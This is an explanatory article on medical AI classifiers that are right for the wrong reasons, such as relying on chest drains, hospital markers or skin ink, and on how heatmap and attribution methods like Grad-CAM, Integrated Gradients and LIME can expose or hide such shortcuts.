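# Explanations as a check on clinical plausibility: finding and correcting medical AI that is right for the wrong reasons

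## What it means to be right for the wrong reason

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for how likely a particular disease is. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set automatically from examples. A classifier can give the correct diagnosis while relying on evidence a clinician would reject, such as a tube in the patient's chest or the marker that one hospital puts on its films. Researchers then call the classifier right for the wrong reason. If it relies on the tube, it may miss the disease in a patient who doesn't have one.

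One way to look for the fault is to have clinicians judge whether an explanation of the model's output makes medical sense. For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap laid over the image to show how much each region contributed to the output.

### Why a test score can miss the fault

To build a classifier, engineers randomly split a collection of already diagnosed images into a larger training set and a smaller test set. An optimisation procedure goes through the training set many times, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the recorded diagnoses. The procedure uses no knowledge of anatomy, so the model can learn any pattern of pixels that separates the sick from the healthy in that collection. The engineers then run the model on the test set and count how often it is right.

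The test catches a model that has only memorised its training images, because such a model does badly on new ones. But it misses a model that has learned a pattern found throughout the collection for reasons unconnected with the disease, because the random division puts that pattern in both parts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network easily sorted new pictures that followed the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have passed the first test, because the moons were smaller. Only a test set that differs from the training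 data in the right respect can show which rule a model has learned. Varying the size of the shapes, for example, would expose a model that counts pixels but not one that relies on position.

In medicine, the counterpart of position is often an artefact, something in the image or record that is not part of the disease, such as a ruler, a drain or a time stamp. An artefact can appear in thousands of images without causing harm. A shortcut is a feature the model has learned to use that predicts the label in the available data but is not evidence of the disease.

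### The chest drain: an invented example and a real one

A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space around it, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 chest X-rays with the following make-up (the numbers are invented).

| | Drain present | No drain | Total |
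|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No collapsed lung | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Now suppose that the model detects only drains and answers "collapsed lung" whenever it finds one. It is right about the 160 treated patients and the 760 people with neither a collapse nor a drain, so its accuracy is 92%. Its sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs it catches, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of the other films it correctly clears, is 760 out of 800, or 95%. These figures are respectable for a model that uses no information about the lung. But doctors had already diagnosed and treated the 160 patients it catches, and it misses all 40 untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

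*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a milder version of this in a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no drain. He then labelled the test X-rays for drains and found that 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had one. The network's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. A pure drain detector would do no better than chance on X-rays without drains, so this network had learned something else as well. But the published figure of 0.87 overstated how well it would find untreated cases, which are life-threatening,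 whereas treated ones are usually benign.

Later studies found gaps of different sizes. One classifier in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) scored 0.85 on films with drains and 0.77 on films without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested small classifiers built on MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and text, and reports 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without on films from ChestX-ray14. Such a gap suggests that a classifier may be relying on the drains but doesn't prove it, because films with drains may be easier to classify for other reasons.

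Sorting the test films by drain also requires someone to think of drains first, and it takes labels that ChestX-ray14 does not supply. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) had to train a separate drain detector, using another dataset's annotations for some of the films, before it could study the problem in that collection.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) removed the doubt about cause by adding the artefacts themselves. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and added a fake hospital tag to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images that showed the condition. They tagged the test images in the same proportion. Other runs used bright vertical lines or a blocked-out strip at the bottom of the image. For all three artefacts, AUROC rose with the share of contaminated images and came close to a perfect 1 when every positive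 training image carried the artefact, so anyone choosing a model by test score would have picked the most contaminated one.

Researchers often call this behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to signals unrelated to the arithmetic. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists it among several names that separate research communities use for the same failure, often without citing one another.

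### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation might raise the suspicion that a model is right for the wrong reason, even when its test score does not. Whether it can do so depends on two easily confused properties. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what a clinician would accept as medical evidence. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used to reach its answer.

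In the invented drain detector example, a heatmap that highlights the tube is faithful, because the model used the tube, but implausible, because no radiologist diagnoses a collapsed lung from its treatment. A heatmap that highlights the collapsed lung would seem plausible to the radiologist but would be unfaithful. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues describe a similar case, using "fidelity" to mean faithfulness. If a flawed classifier separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information printed in the background, a heatmap that highlights that text scores low on plausibility but may score high on fidelity. They recommend measuring the two independently.

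Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can ask clinicians to rate an explanation, or compute how much a heatmap overlaps the area that experts have marked as containing the finding. The result depends on who judges. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as varying with the user's knowledge and biases. Nobody can read a neural network's true reasons from its internal numbers and compare them with the explanation, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the highlighted region and seeing whether the output changes.

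Because plausibility is convenient, researchers often use it to evaluate explanation methods. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), where XAI stands for explainable AI, cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 that reported a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Choosing a method this way is dangerous because it favors explanations that look right, whether or not they reflect how the model decided. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies reasons for a model's decisions. Its output will tend to sound right, but nothing ties it to the model's actual decision process. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation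 may be the worst case.

### Four combinations

A prediction can be right or wrong, and its explanation can be plausible or implausible. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes the four combinations for a network that classified people in photographs as men or women. The same four combinations apply to medical images.

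| Prediction | Explanation | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Plausible | The model used real evidence, or an unfaithful explanation is covering a shortcut |
| Right | Implausible | The model used a shortcut, the explanation is unfaithful, or the model used a valid sign that clinicians do not know |
| Wrong | Plausible | The model used the relevant region and still got the answer wrong, or the explanation is unfaithful |
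| Wrong | Implausible | An irrelevant feature misled the model, or the explanation is unfaithful |

An ordinary accuracy figure combines the first two rows, so it doesn't separate out right answers with implausible explanations, where shortcuts go unnoticed. In the photographs, Gao and colleagues found correct answers whose heatmaps highlighted a bicycle instead of the man beside it. They selected such cases for correction along with the errors. Where the answer was wrong but the heatmap was sensible, they suspected that the training set had too few similar examples. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which reuses the grid, identifies wrong answers with implausible explanations as an opportunity, because shifting the model's attention to the relevant object may be enough to correct the answer.

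Where to draw the line between plausible and implausible is a choice. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* offers three settings: the highlighted area must contain only relevant objects, contain mostly relevant objects, or overlap with at least one. A heatmap that covers both a collapsed lung and the drain running into it passes on the loosest setting and fails on the strictest. The loosest setting would therefore miss many cases in which the model uses the drain as a shortcut.

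### Three sources of an implausible explanation

A clinician's rejection of an explanation shows that the model is bad only if the explanation is faithful. A poor explanation method can highlight a patient's shoulder even though the model read the lung correctly, and retraining the model would not fix that. A plausibility score alone cannot show whether the model or the explanation method is at fault, because it reflects both, as *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* points out.

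The model may also be right in a way that clinicians could learn from. Geirhos and colleagues remark that agreement with human decision rules is not always the aim, and that in medicine one may want to do better than people do. A model might pick up a valid sign of disease that no textbook lists, and a clinician would rate its explanation lower for that. Both works discuss this only as a possibility in principle and give no medical example, so it is weak grounds for excusing any particular odd heatmap. Still, clinicians' disapproval alone does not prove that a model's reasoning is wrong.

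Deciding whether a model relies on a real sign of the disease or on a shortcut takes evidence from outside the explanation. A real sign should still predict the disease when the data change, while a shortcut should fail when its artefact is absent. The change has to be the relevant one, as with the stars and moons. Testing the drain detector at a second hospital might reveal little, because doctors there also insert drains, but testing it on untreated patients would reveal the fault.

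### Auditing a model and judging one patient

People use explanations for two purposes that have different requirements. In an audit before release, developers or regulators examine a model over many cases to decide whether it has learned a shortcut. At the bedside, a clinician has to decide whether to believe one prediction about one patient. Writers often mention the two purposes together. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), for instance, say in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that explanations let physicians check predictions against established knowledge and detect reliance on artefacts. Lago and colleagues distinguish the needs of developers and clinicians by what each can do next. A developer who learns why a model fails can collect more data and retrain it, whereas a clinician can only use the output or disregard it.

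The auditor also knows the true diagnoses, and so can tell which row of the grid a case belongs to. The clinician doesn't yet know whether the prediction is right, and can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. With the drain detector, a faithful heatmap exposes the fault on the films of the 160 treated patients, where there is a tube to highlight, and an auditor going through those films would soon notice it. But the model cleared the 40 missed patients because they had no tube. A heatmap has no obvious way to mark something absent, so a doctor looking at one of their films may get no warning.

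An implausible explanation helps clinicians only if it accompanies wrong predictions more often than right ones. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) describes the intended use, in which clinicians judge an explanation's plausibility to verify the decision and spot errors, provided the explanation is faithful. But a plausible explanation can also keep a clinician from looking further. *Sensible AI* (2022) imagines a radiologist whose model predicts COVID-19 and highlights areas inside the lungs. Because the disease could reasonably be there, the radiologist may accept the prediction without looking for a more accurate explanation.

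*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports some evidence that plausibility sways doctors. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans, first alone and then with a model's answer and a heatmap. They scored from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their own judgement. The average score was 6.45 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. Agreement is only a rough sign of persuasion, because a surgeon may have reached the same grade unaided.

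The same paper proves a limit on what such persuasion can achieve. Suppose a clinician accepts the model's answer when the explanation looks plausible and otherwise keeps her own. If plausible explanations accompany wrong answers as often as right ones, whether she accepts an answer is unrelated to whether it is wrong, and the pair's accuracy is a weighted average of the model's accuracy and hers. If the model is right 92% of the time and the clinician 88% (invented figures again), the pair cannot do better than 92%, the model's accuracy alone. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, the same researchers found no statistical difference in plausibility between the explanations of right and wrong predictions.

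## Wrong reasons found in medical models

Most shortcuts in medical models come from the way hospitals work. For example, wards use different scanners, and surgeons mark skin before cutting it. These practices leave traces in images and records, and a model can learn to use any trace that tends to accompany the diagnosis. Knowing which traces earlier models relied on helps an auditor decide what to look for in a new one.

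### The hospital an image came from

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied pneumonia detection with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

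Testing on data from a hospital that supplied no training data revealed the fault. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai scored an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The network's pooled score of 0.931 is higher than its score at either hospital alone, which was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. This is possible because AUROC compares pairs of patients, and many pairs in the pooled test set come from different hospitals. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the films, would score 0.861. Roughly nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of the other films came from NIH. If one film is drawn at random from each group, then in about 73% of pairs the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from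 NIH, and ranking by hospital orders these pairs correctly. In another 25%, both films come from the same hospital and the tie counts as half right, which brings the total to about 86%.

A second network, trained only to identify which hospital a film came from, was right on 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right, because the hospitals use different tokens. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty.

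None of this proves that the pneumonia network used which hospital a patient came from. To test that, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
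|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network scored equally well on the pooled films and the Indiana films. The gap between the two scores grew as the hospital became more predictive. The rise in the pooled score is solid evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The size of the drop in the Indiana score is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

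Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department could also help predict pneumonia. The researchers discovered only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

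### Sick and healthy patients from different collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups built detectors by combining X-rays from COVID-19 patients with an older collection from people without the disease. This is the most extreme form of the hospital problem, because anything that distinguishes the two collections also distinguishes the positive X-rays from the negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive X-rays came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, which NIH had collected before the disease existed.

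DeGrave's 2024 dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, includes the final version of the study and these scores. The network reached an AUROC of 0.992 on new films from the same collections but only 0.76 on films from two Spanish collections. Since 0.5 is chance, it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A network trained on the Spanish films did no better when tested on the first network's collections, falling from 0.995 to 0.70, even though both Spanish collections came from the Valencia region and were published by the same research team.

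A drop like this can have innocent causes. For instance, films printed in journals may show unusually clear disease, whereas the Spanish patients were counted as positive because of a laboratory test, whatever their lungs looked like. The researchers therefore counted the Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained when they used simpler networks or networks that other groups had designed for the task.

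Heatmaps gave the first indication of what the network was using. They highlighted some areas of the lungs, but much of the highlighting was on left-right markers, arrows that journals had printed over the films, and the image corners. DeGrave and colleagues then trained image generators to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. The generators changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed on the redrawn films.

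The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing films. When they swapped the markers of one positive and one negative film, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative film rose from about one in a million to about one half. For the positive film it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network would still have called that film positive. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's probability more than the marker swap had, and only four raised the negative film's probability more. In another film, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 collection, raised the odds several hundredfold but left the probability under 1%. Tests on a random sample of films confirmed both effects.

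Retraining the network on only the central 75% of each film, which cut out the text markers, did not improve its performance on outside data. The researchers suggest that the network had many interchangeable shortcuts and could switch to others. Changing the source of the films helped more. A network trained on films of positive and negative patients from the same hospitals over the same period scored 0.80 on outside data, while the network trained on the Spanish set, which was about twenty times larger, scored 0.70. This is further evidence that the mismatched collections caused much of the problem.

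An external test can also miss a shortcut. In both the rebuilt dataset and the Spanish one, COVID-19 was more common among men than women, and networks could recognise a patient's sex from the films. A COVID-19 detector that used sex in one dataset would keep that part of its score when tested on the other.

### Signs of treatment

The chest drain is the best-known shortcut of this kind. In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist discovered it without looking for it, while reviewing the network's mistakes one by one, a procedure the paper calls error auditing. Besides the gap in AUROC, there was a gap in positive predictive value, the share of the network's positive results that were correct. It was 0.90 for cases with a drain and 0.60 for cases without.

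The researchers did not erase or add drains to see whether the network's answer changed, so their evidence that it used drains is weaker than the evidence that the network in the COVID-19 study used the markers. They also did not test the network at another hospital, but Zech and colleagues warn that a network relying on this kind of shortcut may pass such a test and still fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated.

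An image can contain subtler traces of treatment than a tube, such as the type of scanner used. Staff use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues suggest that a pneumonia network could learn to give any image from a portable scanner a higher score. Its score would then reflect the staff's judgement of how ill the patient was.

Whether a medical device in an image is a shortcut depends on the model's task. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that sorted X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands into normal and abnormal. It did best on limbs containing metal hardware, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.91 overall. It is reasonable to call a limb with a metal plate abnormal, so the plate is fair evidence for that task, but it would be a shortcut if the task were to find new fractures.

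### Marks made by clinicians

Dermatologists often draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the violet ink affects a melanoma classifier that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. The classifier assessed three sets of images of the same 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas: one set without ink, one with ink, and one with the inked images cropped to remove the ink.

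| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles cleared (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) |
| With ink | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) |
| With ink, cropped | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) |

When the images contained ink, the network wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless moles. Heatmaps also highlighted the ink. Because each set of images showed the same lesions, the comparison is much stronger evidence than a difference between two groups of patients. The network probably came to depend on ink because dermatologists mark worrying lesions more often than harmless ones, so ink tended to accompany melanoma in the training images. Cropping must also have had some effect besides removing the ink, since the network judged more moles harmless in the cropped images than in the images that never had ink.

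Rulers can have a similar effect because dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that concern them. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) reported that their network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if a ruler lay beside it.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations Are Useful*, examined a widely used public archive of skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and found coloured plasters in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A network trained on those images can learn that a plaster means a harmless lesion, and might then miss a melanoma photographed next to one. Missing a melanoma is worse than the false alarms caused by ink, which lead to unnecessary biopsies. DeGrave's later audit of dermatology classifiers, which used counterfactual images, also found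 that they relied partly on artefacts of how the pictures were taken.

### A true pattern in patient records

A model that uses no images can be right for the wrong reason. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

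Another model, trained on the same records, revealed the fault because it produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors on the project knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but also that their hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

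The pattern was therefore true of the records, and a test on more records of the same kind would have confirmed it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the records correctly learns that asthmatics die half as often as other patients. If a hospital then uses the model's predictions to decide whom to send home, it sends the asthmatics home, and 20% of them die. The prediction was accurate only because doctors were already giving asthmatics intensive care, which they would stop doing if they followed the model.

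The project's members could not tell whether the neural network had also learned the asthma rule, but they had good reason to suspect it, since the network was trained on the same records. They worried less about the asthma rule than about similar patterns nobody had thought to look for, and they decided not to use the network on patients. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that shows the effect of each factor as a curve, which a doctor can inspect and edit. Asthma again appeared to lower a patient's risk, as did a history of chest pain or heart disease, probably because such patients get care sooner.

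### Diet from a knee X-ray

Recognising that the pattern in the asthma case was misleading took medical knowledge. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose a task where success obviously could not come from medical insight. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The more than 25,000 X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection that also records what patients eat. ZME Science reports accuracy of 63% for beans and 73% for beer.

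An accuracy of 73% means little without knowing how many of the patients avoided beer, since always giving the more common answer might be just as accurate. But the results were statistically significant, and the researchers do not attribute them to chance. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they also do not believe the networks had discovered a real link between knees and diet.

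The films do contain information that could be indirectly related to diet. The same group found that a network could identify the clinical centre from a knee film with more than 95% accuracy (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*). Hill told Healthcare in Europe that another network could learn the year of the X-ray. If eating habits differ between the cities where the centres are, recognising the centre would help a network predict whether a patient eats beans. Sex and age probably contribute too, since both affect the knee and are associated with differences in drinking. The patterns persisted despite the group's attempts to clean up the images beforehand.

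Auditors can use this experiment by training a network on the same images to predict something the images should not reveal. If the network succeeds, a good score on the real task is weak evidence that the model has learned any medicine.

### The laboratory's signature on a tissue slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope, and laboratories differ in how they stain and scan the slices. Many recent classifiers for images of these slices start from a foundation model, a large network that has been trained on many such images and converts a new one into a list of numbers. Developers then train a small classifier on those numbers. If the numbers also encode which laboratory an image came from, any classifier trained on them can learn to use that information.

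De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten publicly available foundation models. For each image, they found the other images that the model represented with the most similar numbers. Among these neighbours, they counted those that showed the same kind of tissue or cancer but came from another medical centre, and those that came from the same centre but showed something else. They divided the first count by the second to get a score they call the robustness index. A score above 1 means that biology affects the model's representation more than the medical centre does. Only one of the ten models scored above 1, and only slightly.

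The medical centre was easier to predict from the models' numbers than the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers built on these models got the cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse the image with images of other cancers from the same centre. This is good evidence that the classifiers used the centre's signature in diagnosis.

Models that read pathology slides can also rely on the wrong biological feature. Researchers at the University of Warwick examined more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers. According to ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology*, they concluded that many systems for predicting a tumour's biology from microscope images may rely on visual shortcuts. In bowel cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur in tumours with faulty DNA repair, which changes the appearance of the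 tissue. A network trained to detect BRAF mutations could score well by recognising faulty repair, then fail on patients who have one without the other. A pathologist would see nothing odd in the network's heatmap, because it would highlight real tumour.

### Faults with a location and faults without one

Auditors choosing an explanation method will find it most useful to sort these cases by whether the fault has a location in the image. A researcher can cover a localised fault, or paste it into another image, and measure the effect. A diffuse fault is a property of the whole image, such as its contrast or the tint of a stain.

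| What the model can use | Example | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Metal token or text marker | Pneumonia, COVID-19 | Localised |
| Chest drain | Collapsed lung | Localised |
| Ink, ruler or plaster | Melanoma | Localised |
| Position of the shoulders | COVID-19 | Partly localised |
| Scanner and image processing | Pneumonia, knee X-rays | Diffuse |
| Staining and slide scanning | Cancer type | Diffuse |
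| Patient's sex | COVID-19 | Diffuse |
| Asthma in the record | Death from pneumonia | No image |

A heatmap shows where in an image the evidence lies, so it suits localised faults. If it concentrates on a drain or a patch of ink, a viewer can understand the problem from the heatmap alone. Shoulder position is harder to identify because the heatmap highlights the collarbones, while the model is relying on how high they appear in the frame. A viewer has to compare many films to work that out.

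Hospital identity belongs in both groups. A heatmap can reveal the metal token because it has a location, but covering the token would not repair the model, because most of the remaining regions also identify the hospital.

Other checks also tend to miss diffuse faults. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that auditors usually sort test images by recorded attributes such as age or sex, and clinical records don't include small differences in how a scanner forms an image. Software that flags unusual images often misses these differences because they are too slight. Finding them takes a tool that tests for the specific property. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each test for one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists,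 differences in sharpness and contrast alone helped to separate positive films from negative ones. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences.

A heatmap can make a faulty model look sound when the model relies on a cue spread across the whole image. For example, a network might identify the hospital from the texture of the whole film, including the part over the lungs. The heatmap may then highlight the lungs, and a radiologist checking for pneumonia would have no reason to object.

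## Choosing an explanation that can show the fault

Explanation methods differ in what they compute, so each can show some kinds of fault and not others. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious therefore needs to know whether the method could have shown the fault if there was one.

Most methods are post hoc, meaning that an auditor applies them to a classifier after training. A few classifiers are built with a readable structure.

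### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

*MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) calls Grad-CAM the most commonly used explanation tool in medical imaging. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, which process an image through a series of layers. The last of these layers divides the image into a coarse grid of H × W positions. At each position, it measures how strongly each of many learned patterns is present. The values for one pattern across the grid form a channel. The network in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) turns a 320 × 320 pixel X-ray into a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 channels.

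Many networks then finish with two simple steps. Average pooling replaces each channel by its average over the grid. A linear layer multiplies each average by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. This gives the class score z, which the network converts into a probability. If āₖ is the average of channel k, wₖ is its weight for the disease and b is the bias, then

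z = b + Σₖ wₖ āₖ

A class activation map uses the same weights but skips the averaging. If Aₖ(u, v) is the value of channel k at position (u, v), the map's value there is

M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v)

Now add up the map over all positions. Each channel contributes its weight times the sum of its values, and that sum is HW times the channel's average. The total is therefore HW times Σₖ wₖ āₖ, which is z − b:

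Σ M(u, v) = HW(z − b)

In a 2 × 2 map with 6 and 2 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row, the four values add up to 8, so z − b = 8/4 = 2.

Grad-CAM produces almost the same map as class activation mapping, but it also works on networks with other endings. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the score's average gradient over the grid, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative values to zero. In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, every gradient in channel k equals wₖ/HW, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map divided by HW, with negative values set to zero.

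The example becomes 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.25. These add up to 2.25, while z − b is 2, because Grad-CAM has replaced a contribution of −0.25 with 0. A viewer cannot tell a position that counted against the disease from one that had no effect. If the −1 had been −9, the Grad-CAM map would look identical, but z − b would be 0.

This matters for shortcuts that lower a score. If a skin classifier has learned to treat a coloured plaster as a sign of a harmless lesion, the plaster may have a negative value in the melanoma map, and Grad-CAM would leave that area blank. An auditor can find the fault by displaying the map with its negative values.

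The identity also limits what a map can add to the score. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map spatially rearranges evidence the score already summarises, so it is not an independent check on the decision. A confident false alarm has a high score, which must come from large positive values somewhere in the grid, so strong highlighting is not evidence that the answer is right.

The location of the highlighting does add information, because the identity fixes only the total. All 8 units in the example could lie over the lung or over a hospital's metal token, and only the map shows which. But the map's grid is coarse. Blake and colleagues mention a network for three-dimensional brain scans whose last layer had 3 × 3 × 3 positions for a scan of 120 × 120 × 120 points. Each position covers a cube 40 points wide, too large to separate a small marker from the anatomy beside it.

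### Gradient and relevance maps

A gradient map shows how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This sensitivity can differ from the pixel's contribution to the score. Suppose a drain detector's score is so high that it has levelled off. Brightening the tube a little barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though erasing the tube would reverse the answer.

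Several methods modify the plain gradient:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps, which makes the result less speckled.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network, which gives sharper pictures.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a blank baseline image, changes it gradually into the real one and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline.

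Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a pixel that equals the baseline always gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, a blacked-out strip at the edge of an X-ray gets zero however much the model relies on it. Changing the baseline to grey causes the same problem for pixels of that grey.

Relevance propagation starts from the class score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. At each unit, it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays roughly constant, so the map, like Grad-CAM's, redistributes the class score across the image, but in much finer detail. The exact rules for dividing relevance vary, and the map depends on which rule is used.

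The way software displays a map can hide as much as the way it computes one. *When Explanations Lie*, a 2026 teaching notebook for medical imaging students, warns that taking absolute values hides whether a pixel supports or opposes the diagnosis. The common practice of rescaling each map separately makes weak evidence look as intense as strong evidence.

### LIME and SHAP

Another approach is to hide part of the image and see how the score changes. The simplest version, occlusion, slides a plain patch across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. It needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can use it on a commercial product whose internals are secret.

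Occlusion can miss a shortcut when the image contains more than one cue that triggers it. Suppose a film carries two hospital marks, and the model returns 0.9 if either is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Hiding either mark alone leaves the score at 0.9, so the occlusion map highlights neither. LIME and SHAP avoid this by hiding regions in combination.

LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the image with different superpixels hidden and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's score based on which superpixels are visible. Each superpixel's weight in the formula is its contribution to the score. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies per explanation.

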